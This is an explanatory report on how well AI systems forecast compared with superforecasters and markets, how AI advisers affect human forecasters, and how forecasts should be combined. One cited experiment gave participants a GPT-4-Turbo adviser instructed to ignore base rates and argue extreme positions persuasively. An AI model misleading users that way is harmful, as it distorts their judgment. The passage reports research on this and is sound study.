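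Good Judgment also objected to the questions. The institute's own examples of market questions included whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment argued that these are effectively dataset questions and differ from the problems its clients bring. It said its superforecasters still did better than AI models in its client work, but acknowledged that the sample was small.

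The most serious accusation was that models copied market prices, which would make them look like good forecasters without doing any forecasting. ForecastBench shows its participants the market price from ten days before the forecasts are due, and an earlier post by the institute reported a correlation of 0.994 between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the prices it was shown.

Dominus calculated that in August 2026, someone who submitted the market price as their forecast would have scored 70.9 on the benchmark's index for market questions. The institute's own test models scored 51.5 without the price, barely better than answering 50% every time. With the price they scored 68.1, so they would have done better by copying it. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price, and none was demonstrably more accurate after a correction for the number of tests.

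Cassi scored 76.6 and the superforecasters 75.6. Copying the market price can't account for all of Cassi's score, because submitting the up-to-date price on the final day would have scored only 72.3. The superforecasters had also seen the market prices. One of them wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Both Cassi and the superforecasters seem to have improved on the market's forecast by similar amounts. The evidence for this is modest, since they pass the statistical test only if they are treated as cases chosen in advance, not as the best of 527.

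Good Judgment also pointed to a test by the *Financial Times*, which compared an AI system with the market and with superforecasters on US interest rate decisions since November 2024. The AI system did about as well as the market, partly because it relied heavily on market data. The superforecasters did better than both. Before the September 2025 decision, they gave a rate cut a 100% chance, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system had been below 90%. The Federal Reserve did cut rates, but one decision is weak evidence of skill, and a 100% forecast would have received an infinitely bad logarithmic score if there had been no cut.

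Some of the company's numbers are now out of date. In a response to a February 2026 survey, Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the company reported that superforecasters led the overall leaderboard and were almost 50% more accurate on market questions than the nearest AI system. In April it gave their scores on market questions as 80.3 and 75.8. Both statements were made before Cassi's system first moved ahead on market questions, on June 29. (The superforecasters' score has fallen since April although their forecasts haven't changed, because the index also depends on how hard the whole pool of questions is.)

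As the earlier piece argued, developers enter many AI systems, and with enough attempts one will eventually beat the human score by luck. That is still a good reason not to make much of a narrow lead by the current top system. But luck is a less convincing explanation for the 17 entries that ranked above the superforecasters by July on the preliminary leaderboard, which covers only dataset questions.

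### Professionals against bots

Metaculus avoids the problem of an old human baseline by giving people and bots the same questions at the same time. In its spring 2026 FutureEval tournament, 173 bots forecast 297 questions, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of those questions, and the bots could not see their answers. Metaculus then compared the professionals' combined forecasts with the combined forecasts of the ten best bots. It picked those bots by their results on the questions the professionals didn't answer, so a bot couldn't be picked because it was lucky on the shared ones.

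Metaculus compares the two teams with a form of the logarithmic score. On a yes-or-no question, a lead of 20 points means that the leading team gave the actual outcome a probability about 22% higher than the other team did, while a lead of 0.26 points means a probability about 0.3% higher.

| Season | Pros' average lead per question | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | 11.3 | 0.7 to 21.8 |
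| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 8.9 | −1.0 to 18.8 |
| First quarter of 2025 | 17.7 | 7.0 to 28.3 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | 20.03 | 11.41 to 28.63 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | −2.37 to 4.87 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | – |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives a p-value of 0.935 for the Pros' small summer lead, which could easily be due to chance. In its July response, Good Judgment had quoted Metaculus as saying that Pros led "by a large margin" in every quarterly contest. That was true of most seasons up to the middle of 2025 but is no longer.

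The Pros did better in the individual rankings. In spring, nine of the ten Pros beat every bot. In summer, four did, and Pros took six of the top ten places. Individual results depend more on luck than team results do, but the drop from nine to four fits other evidence that bots are catching up.

In the spring, the Pro team had the better forecast on 64% of the questions, but the bot team made up most of the difference by winning some of the others by larger margins. The bots were slightly ahead on questions that asked for a number and slightly behind on questions with fixed options, though the samples were too small to be sure of either difference.

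In the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest, people and bots compete as individuals on about 50 questions. Humans finished first and second in spring 2026, and a bot from Preseen came third. Metaculus forecasters then put the chance of a bot winning the summer contest at 15%, according to Astral Codex Ten. De Neufville reported that on August 20, with the contest still running, a bot was in first place and bots held half of the top ten places. He compared such results to exhibition matches and cautioned that they don't prove AI systems are as good as human forecasters.

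Some developers point to trading profits instead. One told Alexander that an AI system had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Even if that is accurate, the profit may reflect speed more than judgment, because a bot can look for mispriced contracts in hundreds of markets every week. People whose bots lost money are also less likely to talk about them at a conference.

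It is unclear whether AI will become much better than people at forecasting. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan have predicted that it won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events, because most of the remaining error comes from chance. If they are right, AI scores should level off near the best human scores. The 2026 results fit that prediction, but they would look much the same if AI were about to overtake people. Alexander expects the answer to be fairly clear within a year or two.

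### AI forecasts of catastrophe

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook, or AIRO, a public dashboard of catastrophe forecasts made entirely by AI. It uses the four eligible models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI benchmarks, and includes no more than one model from each family. At launch these were GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro from OpenAI, and Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 from Anthropic.

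In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), four AI models make new forecasts every week. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads the sources and submits probabilities with a short explanation. The dashboard shows the unweighted median of the four answers. People would find it tedious to answer so many questions every week, and expensive experts would probably refuse.

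AIRO uses the usual 10% threshold for a global catastrophe. The table compares its first forecasts, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), with human experts' median answers to similar questions in the LEAP survey in May and June.

| Catastrophe | By | AIRO | LEAP experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI | 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% |
| Caused by AI | 2050 | 6% | 2% |
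| Caused by AI | 2100 | 12.3% | 5% |
| Any cause | 2030 | 1.1% | – |
| Any cause | 2050 | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| Any cause | 2100 | 19% | 10% |

The models' median probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 is three times the experts', and slightly higher than even the 5% the experts gave assuming rapid AI progress. The models may forecast faster progress than the experts do, or they may assign a higher risk to powerful AI. The headline figures don't show which.

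AIRO's forecast for the following 12 months was 0.01%. For the total to reach 0.47% by the end of 2030, the risk after those 12 months has to average about 0.14% a year, which is 14 times as high. Between 2031 and 2050 it has to average about 0.28% a year. This pattern is reasonable if AI is going to become much more powerful, but it means that nearly all the risk comes from systems that don't exist yet. A year without a catastrophe would therefore be almost no evidence about whether the 6% forecast is right.

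The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra), with a median of 6%. The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, so the other two forecasts must both have been between 4.5% and 7.5%. Three of the models therefore roughly agreed, and Opus 5's forecast was much lower. The median could also change just because different models were used. If a newer model replaced Opus 5 and forecast 8%, the median would rise to between 6.75% and 7.5%, even if the other three forecasts stayed the same.

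The dashboard also includes conditional forecasts. In September, the models' median forecast for the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index on March 10, 2027 was 176. Each model was then asked to assume a higher score, which it had given only a one in four chance of being exceeded. Under that assumption, the forecast for an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose from 0.47% to about 0.67%, a factor of 1.42.

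### Does the record carry over to catastrophes?

The Forecasting Research Institute justifies the dashboard partly by the models' results on ForecastBench. But the systems that matched superforecasters there were mostly specialised ones like Cassi's, whereas AIRO uses general models with a research program around them. Alexander wrote in November that general models were about six months behind the specialised systems. This gap is likely to close soon, and it is the smallest problem with using ForecastBench to support forecasts about 2050.

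Skill on short-term questions may not extend to long-term ones. In the XPT, people with high and low estimates of existential risk did about equally well on the questions that had resolved. An AI system that matched their accuracy on short-term questions could give either a high or a low estimate of existential risk, and its accuracy on those questions would not show which estimate was correct.

ForecastBench is also a very weak test of how well systems estimate small probabilities. If the true chance of something is 2% and a model gives 6%, its expected Brier score gets worse by only (0.06 − 0.02)², or 0.0016. The confidence interval for Cassi's score on market questions is more than 20 times as wide. A system could therefore exaggerate every small risk by a factor of three without noticeably affecting its ranking.

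Researchers can test small probabilities directly in an artificial world. The institute's staff told Alexander that they were working with Freeciv, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can save a game, play it forward many times and count how often an event happens, such as the capture of a city. Unlike the real world, this gives a true probability to compare with a model's forecast.

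*ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) tested models on questions about simulated worlds. For 300 questions about unlikely events, the true probability averaged 2%, while the models' average forecasts ranged from 13% to 34%. Some of that error arises because the researchers chose events with very low true probabilities, and a forecaster who makes random errors will tend to be too high on such events. But the models also did badly on 750 questions with mid-range probabilities, where their forecasts had a correlation of 0.19 with the true probabilities, compared with 0.47 for a simple base rate. Most of the models that gave the lowest forecasts for unlikely events gave low forecasts for everything.

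This result is a warning that a model can reason competently about a situation and still be far off about how unlikely something is. It doesn't justify dividing AIRO's numbers by ten, because the game tests models in an unfamiliar setting with few past cases to look up, and AIRO's models do give very small probabilities, such as 0.01% for the coming year.

Conditional forecasts are even less reliable. When the institute tested AI models in about late 2025, the models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Alexander was told that they seemed not to fully understand conditional questions. The experts he spoke to a year later expected gradual improvement, but thought that AI was still worse than top superforecasters at this and were working on a better test. There are some signs of progress. In *ForecastBench-Sim*, when new information should have shifted a probability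 by more than five percentage points, models moved their forecasts in the right direction between 86% and 94% of the time. Getting the direction right is enough to support the claim that faster AI progress raises the risk, which few people dispute, but not enough to support a specific figure such as a factor of 1.42.

Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead a government, as the example of mask mandates showed. A high capability score in March 2027 could indicate a race between companies that are cutting corners on safety. If so, slowing AI research without ending the race would reduce the risk by less than the forecast suggests. Forecasters could try to separate these effects by asking about every combination of causes. Ten yes-or-no factors produce 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a person but feasible for an AI system. At least one company already tries something similar,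 but nobody has studied how well it works.

AIRO raises the further difficulty that the models are forecasting risks from systems like themselves. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models in November for the probability, with no deadline, that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human control. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. When 1,321 AI researchers answered the same question, the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%.

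The models probably agree because they learned from the same writing about AI risk. About 18% of their explanations mentioned experts, surveys or forecasters, and letting the models reason for longer hardly changed their estimates. If their agreement does come from shared sources, asking more models adds little information, and the close agreement among three of AIRO's four models is much weaker evidence than agreement among people who studied the question separately. AIRO's models can also search the web, so they may have read the LEAP experts' forecasts before making their own.

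Kauk found that more expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Copying alone doesn't obviously explain this pattern. More capable models may estimate the risk more accurately. They may also have retained more of the literature on AI risk from their training data, or their developers may have trained them differently. A company that sells AI has an interest in how its models answer such questions, and training can change those answers without any new evidence about the risk. Kauk suggests checking whether the estimates stay the same when developers leave published forecasts out of the training data.

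Alexander, who is more enthusiastic about AI forecasters than most, also hesitated to trust them on something unprecedented. He asked two of them for the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. One gave 1% and the other 2.2%. His own movement was spending heavily to promote this policy. He decided that the question was probably too unlike those on which the systems had been shown to forecast well, but admitted that this belief was convenient for him.

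## Does an AI assistant make a human forecaster more accurate?

Consulting an AI system before choosing a probability probably makes an ordinary person more accurate, although the main experiment used a model from 2023. Across many kinds of task, however, people with an AI assistant have on average done worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. No published experiment seems to have tested whether consulting AI helps superforecasters, or whether it helps anyone forecast a global catastrophe.

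### An experiment with good and bad advice

For *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger, Park and colleagues asked people recruited online on November 21, 2023 to forecast six numbers for the end of December. The questions ranged from the value of the rouble to the number of migrants who would cross the Mediterranean to Europe, and none asked for a probability. The researchers analysed the answers of 991 people, after excluding those who failed an attention check or never used the chatbot they had been given.

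Two groups had GPT-4-Turbo, which OpenAI had released two weeks earlier. The model had no internet access, and its training data ended in April 2023. The researchers instructed one group's model to act as a superforecaster, starting from base rates, weighing evidence on both sides and giving a range of uncertainty. They instructed the other group's model to ignore base rates, take an extreme position and make its arguments sound reasonable. A control group had DaVinci-003, an older and much weaker model, instructed not to make forecasts.

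The researchers measured how far each answer was from the truth and put the six questions on a common scale. The average error was 0.89 in the control group, 0.68 with the good adviser and 0.64 with the bad one. The good adviser therefore reduced error by 24% and the bad one by 28%, and the difference between them was not statistically significant (p = .391).

One question, which asked for the total computing power of the Bitcoin network, had a large effect on these results. Some people may have given the price of a bitcoin instead. The median answer in the group with the bad adviser was about 100,000 times higher than in the other groups, and closer to the truth. Without that question, the improvement was 41% with the good adviser and 29% with the bad one, and the difference between them became statistically significant (p = .024). The researchers decided to drop the question after seeing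 the data, so a new experiment is needed to confirm that difference. With or without the question, both groups with advisers were more accurate than the control group.

The table compares each adviser's own forecast, when the researchers asked for one directly, with the average error of the people who used it.

| Question | Good adviser's own forecast | Bad adviser's own forecast | Error, control group | Error with good adviser | Error with bad adviser |
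|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US transport share index | 6% too low | 13% too high | 0.89 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Migrants crossing the Mediterranean | 20% too high | 471% too high | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Computing power of the Bitcoin network | 49% too low | 57% too high | 1.99 | 2.10 | 1.47 |
| Commercial flights worldwide | 4% too low | 46% too high | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| AI papers on a preprint site | 55% too low | 322% too high | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
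| Roubles per US dollar | 15% too low | 70% too high | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.78 |

The bad adviser's own forecast was further from the truth on all six questions, but the people who used it did better than the other groups on three of them. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that discussing numbers with a capable model makes people think harder. A simpler explanation is that many people have no idea whether the world has thousands or millions of flights a day, and even a poor forecast keeps them from guessing wildly. This fits the finding that most of the advantage came from the bad adviser's users giving fewer answers with errors large enough to reach the researchers' cap.

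If that explanation is right, assistants should help less with ordinary probability questions, where only an answer very close to 0% or 100% can be wrong by a factor of 100,000. Questions about catastrophes are an exception, because estimates can vary that widely. The public's median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI fell from 2% to 1 in 30 million when the Forecasting Research Institute changed the answer format. An assistant could give people a sense of scale on such a question, but nobody can check whether the scale is right.

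The experiment also had no group that worked without AI. Schoenegger and colleagues gave the control group a weak chatbot so that everyone would spend time on the task. They acknowledge they can't rule out that an assistant makes people less accurate than they would be alone, but they think this is unlikely.

The more skilled half of the sample benefited as much as the less skilled half. This is very weak evidence about superforecasters, because the researchers judged skill from three short questions and people's guesses about how others would answer them. In the control group, the half rated more skilled wasn't significantly more accurate on the main questions.

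### One assistant shared by a whole group

An assistant can make each person more accurate and the group less accurate. When Schoenegger and colleagues excluded the Bitcoin question, the error of the median answer was 0.15 for the control group, 0.11 for the group with the good adviser and 0.28 for the group with the bad one. A median already removes the effect of a few wild guesses, so a group gains little from an adviser that prevents such guesses. If the adviser pushes everyone in the same direction, the median moves too. With the Bitcoin question included, the group with the bad adviser had the most accurate median, and the researchers concluded that the overall effect on groups was unclear.

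The same problem could affect forecasters who have never met. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) points out that many people may privately consult the same AI model, which can make their errors similar without their knowing it. If ten forecasters relied on one model's mistaken account of a missile test, their forecasts would look independent.

GPT-4-Turbo is now three years old. The original GPT-4 did significantly worse than the median of a human crowd in an earlier tournament, but the best AI systems of 2026 are about as accurate as superforecasters. Schoenegger and colleagues anticipated this change by comparing forecasting with chess, where a person could still improve on a computer's play between about 1994 and 2004 but not afterwards. Their experiment shows that a fairly weak AI forecaster could be a useful adviser, but it can't show whether a person still adds anything to the forecasts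 of a strong one.

### Ming's pilot study

In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, Ming (2026) tested people with somewhat newer models on yes-or-no questions. Ming recruited adults with flyers in Berkeley, California, and put them in teams of three. Twelve teams worked without AI, and 14 could consult one of four language models, which ranged from a small version of Llama 3.1 to Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Each team discussed ten live questions from the prediction market Polymarket that resolved between November 2025 and January 2026. Team members then made their own forecasts.

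The scores below are Brier scores multiplied by 100. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 25. Ming analysed 77 people.

| Forecaster | People | Score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 | 14.4 to 15.0 |
| People who mostly adopted the AI's answer | 24 | 10.4 | 9.7 to 11.0 |
| People who used AI to check their own guess | 9 | 31.7 | 20.6 to 42.7 |
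| People who reasoned back and forth with AI | 9 | 3.8 | 3.5 to 4.1 |
| AI alone (average of four models) | – | 5.5 | – |
| Polymarket price | – | 3.5 | – |

Notes on how people worked suggest that the group that did best used the model for facts and data, and thought for themselves about what might interfere with the expected outcome or what the market might be missing. Those who used AI to check a guess tended to become more convinced of it, and they did worse than if they had answered 50% to every question.

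Ming sorted people into the three styles afterwards, according to how they had worked, so these striking differences may reflect the kind of person who chose each style. A fairer test compares everyone who had AI with everyone who didn't. Weighting the three groups by size, the 42 people with AI had an average score of 13.6, compared with 14.7 for people without it. Scores varied so much that this small difference could easily be chance. On average, the people with AI would have done far better by submitting the model's forecasts unchanged.

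The people who supposedly adopted the AI's answers scored 10.4, which is also puzzling because even the weakest of the four models did much better alone, at 7.1. These people may have altered the AI's answers, or the models may have given worse forecasts in conversation than when Ming tested them alone. The paper's summary says this group matched the model, but its results contradict this.

Ming also writes that the best group "matched or exceeded" the market. The group's average of 3.8 was slightly worse than the market's 3.5, so "roughly matched" would be fair. Its lead over AI alone was not quite statistically significant (p = .06), and the AI average included two small models. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro each scored 4.6.

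Nine people is a very small sample, and they weren't fully independent, because teammates discussed the questions together. All nine could have come from three or four teams. The questions also seem to have been fairly easy. A score of 3.5 corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 81% every time, while the market scored 10.0 on the questions that superforecasters answered for ForecastBench in 2024. In a follow-up study, Ming plans to fix the time of each forecast relative to the market price, since anyone who forecasts after the price is recorded may have seen more news.

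The paper's claim about personality is even less secure. Among people with AI, those better at seeing other people's perspectives made smaller errors (r = −0.32). Reasoning ability made almost no difference in this group, though it mattered a great deal among people without AI. If this holds up, a team that selects forecasters for their solo records might miss those who work best with AI.

Ming also gave a separate group of 30 people a model that asked questions instead of giving answers. Nine of them (about 30%) reasoned with it the way the best group had, compared with nine (21%) of those with ordinary models. The users disliked it, rating it between 1 and 2 out of 10.

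### Why people with AI often do worse than AI alone

Research on other tasks also suggests that people often fail to get the full benefit of a good AI system. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to collect and analyse 420 papers in which people worked with generative AI. People with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 70th. But in the experiments that also tested AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. A 2024 analysis by the same researchers, mostly of older kinds of AI, found that people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of people alone and AI alone.

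These are averages over very different tasks, and only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of AI alone. The 2024 analysis found a pattern that seems relevant to forecasting. People and AI together beat either alone when the people were better than the AI to begin with, but fell short of the AI alone when the AI was better. A top AI forecaster is now better than most people and about as good as superforecasters. The averages don't show whether a superforecaster and an AI together would do better than either alone.

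Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though they caution that comparisons between studies don't establish cause and effect. The finding fits the division of work in Ming's best group.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think the usual experiments give people too little chance to learn when to trust the AI. They re-examined the 74 studies in the 2024 analysis. A typical study had one session of about 30 tasks, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. Only ten studies included groups that got such feedback. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development announced an updated version in October 2026, in *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams*, and called the earlier verdict overly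 pessimistic.

When people saw the AI's explanations but never learned the right answers, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. When people got both explanations and feedback, the pair did better by 0.30. An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, and people who find out what happened can learn when to discount it. However, the positive result comes from 24 measurements, and its 95% interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so there may be no real gain. No study in the set randomly assigned some people to receive feedback and others to receive none.

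Feedback also has to be accurate and prompt. A forecaster can learn within weeks whether an assistant is good at predicting ceasefires, but nobody will get useful feedback on its estimate of extinction by 2100.

People can also go wrong by counting the same evidence twice. WebWire's *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively* (2026) describes a theoretical study, by Dingwen Kong and colleagues at MIT, of people who don't realise how much of an AI's information they already have. Suppose a forecaster gives a war a 2% chance, then reads a report of troop movements that would be three times as likely if war were coming. Multiplying the odds by three raises the probability to 5.8%. An AI assistant given the same report also estimates 5.8%. If the forecaster treats this estimate as new evidence and multiplies the odds by three again, the probability rises to 15.5%, even though the assistant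 added no new information.

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) analyses a model of a person who treats an AI assistant's evidence as separate from their own, and so counts any shared evidence twice. A weak assistant makes this person less accurate, while a moderately good one helps because it also brings new information. A very good assistant does best alone, because the person mostly adds noise. Trusting the assistant less reduces the harm from a weak one but loses more of the benefit of a strong one. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) notes that treating the evidence as separate does no harm if the person and the AI have none in common. These are mathematical results about idealised people, and nobody seems to have measured how often real forecasters double-count shared evidence.

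### What professional forecasters do with AI

De Neufville, the superforecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, says top forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. For a question in the Metaculus Cup, for example, Preseen's system monitored Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. He now thinks intuitive judgment matters less than he once believed, because people often use it as a substitute for research they don't have time to do. He thinks the open question is how much human supervision AI forecasters still need. He also says AI systems sometimes miss connections that other forecasters would make, which is one reason to keep a person involved.

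Good Judgment uses AI throughout its work, from writing questions to writing reports, but always involves people in forecasts for clients, an approach it calls "Superforecasters plus AI". Its chief argument for keeping people, which Warren Hatch of the company gave to the *New York Times*, is that AI relies on the past, so humans will still have a role when data is sparse and conditions are changing. That is plausible for a new kind of crisis, but uncertainty alone may not favour people. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) cites a large field experiment on retail sales in which fully automated forecasts did best when uncertainty was high and the horizon was short. However, shops have plenty of data on past sales, and there is no comparable record for nuclear crises.

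In *Forecasting Best Practices*, published by the research organisation RAND, two successful RAND forecasters described a more limited use of AI. Joseph Matveyenko, who had the best accuracy score in an internal tournament, chooses a statistical method and has a chatbot help write the code. Chris Adams, who wrote the tournament's best explanation of a forecast in September, likes AI summaries of other people's arguments but reads what others think only after making his own forecast. Both work out the base rate themselves.

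These accounts show which tasks skilled people delegate, but not whether delegating makes their forecasts better. De Neufville works with a company that sells AI forecasts, and Good Judgment sells human ones. Adams thinks questions about extremely unlikely events often have little practical value, so he didn't design his routine with catastrophes in mind.

### The missing experiment

Nobody seems to have published a controlled test in which some superforecasters can consult AI and others can't. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, an August 2026 survey of the field, cites one preregistered experiment and one small pilot in its discussion of people forecasting with AI. Judging by the descriptions, these are the studies by Schoenegger and Ming. Schoenegger's had ordinary people forecast quantities with a 2023 model, and Ming's had nine people in its most important group.

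A useful experiment would randomly assign superforecasters to work with or without a current AI system, and would score the system alone on the same questions. It would need a lot of questions, because even a helpful assistant might change the scores only slightly. Superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083 on ForecastBench's market questions in 2024, so a 10% improvement would lower it by only about 0.008. With 57 questions, the margin of error on their lead over the market was about twice that. Halving the margin, to roughly the size of the improvement, would take four times as many questions, or more than 200.

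Catastrophe questions are harder still, because researchers can't score the answers. Researchers could see whether forecasters with AI changed their minds or agreed more with each other, but neither would show that the forecasters had become more accurate. In the study of AI and laboratory skills, Parry and colleagues found that the range of biological risk forecasts narrowed after people saw the trial's results and each other's numbers. An AI assistant might also narrow the range just by giving everyone the same number.

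Researchers could get closer to an answer by testing whether assistants improve forecasts of the early steps toward a catastrophe, such as two nuclear powers exchanging fire this year. They could also run tests in simulated worlds where the true probability of a rare event is known. Until someone does this, the case for using AI in catastrophe forecasts depends on evidence from other subjects.

### A routine for forecasting with AI

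The following routine is based on the evidence above, but nobody has tested it as a whole, and some steps have much better support than others.

1. Write down a probability and the main reasons for it before opening the assistant. The record makes it possible to see later whether the AI helped. Adams follows a similar rule with other people's opinions. No forecasting experiment has compared this order with asking the AI first, and it carries a risk, because the people in Ming's pilot who started with a guess and used AI to check it did worst of all.

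2. Ask for the AI's own forecast in a new conversation, without mentioning yours. If the assistant has already seen your number and your reasons, its answer is partly based on them, and agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. This follows from the work on double-counting, though only in theory.

3. Give the assistant research to do, and ask it what would make your estimate wrong. It can search for past cases, check dates and read documents in other languages while you think about what could interrupt the expected course of events. Ming's best group worked roughly like this, and Vaccaro and colleagues found better results across many tasks when people and AI did different parts of the work. Check the sources behind any fact that changes your forecast.

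4. List what the AI knew that you didn't. If its case rests on the same news report as yours, its agreement is no reason to raise or lower your number. If it found a relevant past case that you had missed, that is a reason to move. In the example of the troop movements, this step would have kept the forecast at 5.8%.

5. When you still disagree, ask which of you has the better record on this kind of question. Many people would do better to move most of the way to a strong AI system's number on short-term questions, since the people with AI in Ming's pilot scored much worse on average than the models alone. A superforecaster has less reason to give way. Neither has a record on the chance of extinction, so there the AI's number is worth treating as one more opinion, probably based on surveys you have already read.

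6. In a team, collect everyone's first estimate before anyone shares what an AI said, and avoid having everyone rely on the same model. In the 2023 experiment, leaving out the Bitcoin question, a biased assistant nearly doubled the error of the group's median even though it helped individuals.

7. Keep three numbers for each question: your first estimate, the AI's forecast and your final answer. Score all three when the question resolves. If their average Brier scores after 100 questions were 0.15, 0.10 and 0.13, the AI would have helped, but you would have done better still by moving further towards it. Berger and colleagues' results suggest that this kind of feedback helps people learn when to rely on an AI, although that evidence comes from comparing different studies. For nuclear war, the questions that resolve soon enough are about events such as border clashes and missile tests, so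 the record will show whether the assistant helps with the early steps of a catastrophe forecast and leave the later ones untested.

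## How should human and AI forecasts be combined?

People and AI systems can also forecast separately, with their forecasts then combined using a formula. Forecasters don't see each other's answers first, so they can't follow bad advice or ignore good advice. On short-term questions, combined forecasts have usually been slightly more accurate than human forecasts alone, but not always more accurate than the best single source. For probabilities near zero, the choice of formula can make the result several times higher or lower, and there is almost no evidence about which formula is best.

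### Averaging small probabilities

If three forecasters put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1%, 1% and 10%, their mean is 3.7% and their median is 1%. The geometric mean of odds, which Samotsvety used for its London forecasts, gives about 1.03%. The three methods hardly differ when the forecasts are nearer 50%.

| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55%, 60%, 70% | 61.7% | 60% | 61.9% |
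| 0.1%, 1%, 10% | 3.7% | 1% | 1.03% |
| 0.1%, 1%, 50% | 17.0% | 1% | 2.1% |
| 0.0001%, 1%, 10% | 3.7% | 1% | 0.10% |

The highest forecast largely determines the mean. The geometric mean responds to ratios, so one tiny forecast can lower it sharply, and a single forecast of zero makes the result zero. The median, which AIRO uses for its four models, is largely unaffected by extreme forecasts at either end. This limits the effect of typing errors and wild guesses, but a lone forecaster who had noticed something important would also have little effect on the result.

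The best way to combine forecasts depends on why the forecasters disagree. If one of three forecasters has the right understanding of the world and nobody can tell which, each forecast has a one in three chance of being right, and the correct combined probability is the mean. If all three understand the problem equally well and their forecasts are each off by some random factor, the geometric mean makes more sense.

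The 2023 debate about AI risk looks more like the first case. The sceptics' final median was 0.12% and the concerned group's was 20%. The mean of the two is about 10%, and the geometric mean of odds gives 1.7%. Anyone who reports only one of these averages is implicitly taking a position on what kind of disagreement it is.

Ordinary questions offer some evidence in favour of the median. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, gives Brier scores for median and mean forecasts on 498 ForecastBench questions. The public's median scored 0.145 and its mean 0.159, while the superforecasters' scores were almost the same, at 0.111 and 0.112. A median seems to help most when some answers are careless. The comparison didn't include the geometric mean, and a Brier score averaged over ordinary questions can't show which rule best distinguishes 1% from 0.1%.

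### Track records and extremizing

It makes sense to give more weight to people with good records when the new questions are similar to the ones they were judged on. *Hybrid forecasting of geopolitical events* (Benjamin, Morstatter and colleagues, 2023) describes SAGE, a system that gave more weight to people with good records. It also favored recent forecasts, people who updated often in small steps, and those who wrote longer explanations with more sources.

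When none of a set of rare events happens, the lowest forecasts score best, so weighting forecasters by past accuracy could favor people whose forecasts are ten times too low. In the XPT, short-run accuracy had no clear connection with forecasts of existential risk, so weighting by it there would mostly add noise.

Extremizing, or pushing an average towards 0% or 100% as the Good Judgment Project did, is even riskier. The usual formula treats 50% as the starting point, so it lowers any average below that. Suppose two forecasters both start from a base rate of 0.1%, see independent pieces of evidence, and each raise their forecast to 1%. Each piece of evidence multiplied the odds by about ten, so together they should multiply the odds by about a hundred, which gives a combined forecast of roughly 9%. Extremizing the forecasters' 1% average by squaring its odds would give about 0.01%.

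A safer version would push the average away from the base rate rather than from 50%. That requires an agreed base rate, which forecasters often don't have for catastrophes. It also requires that the forecasters have different evidence. If both had read the same report, the right answer would have been 1%.

SAGE's results are another reason to adjust combined forecasts only slightly. Its best method moved them slightly towards the middle at the start of the season and only slightly towards the extremes by the end. Benjamin and colleagues identified this milder adjustment as the main difference between that method and their other ways of combining human forecasts.

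### Three models may count as little more than one

Averaging works because people's errors partly cancel out. The squared error of the average forecast equals the average squared error of the individual forecasts minus their variance. If two people give probabilities of 10% and 30% to an event that doesn't happen, their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.09, which average 0.05. The variance of their forecasts is 0.01, so the average forecast of 20% has a squared error of 0.04. If both had said 20%, the variance would be zero and averaging would not reduce the error.

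What matters over many questions is the correlation between errors, written *r*. If *n* forecasters make errors of similar size, and every pair has the same correlation, their average is as reliable as that of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent forecasters. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 count as about 2.1 forecasters. Three AI models with a correlation of 0.77 count as about 1.2, and adding more such models could never raise the total above 1.3.

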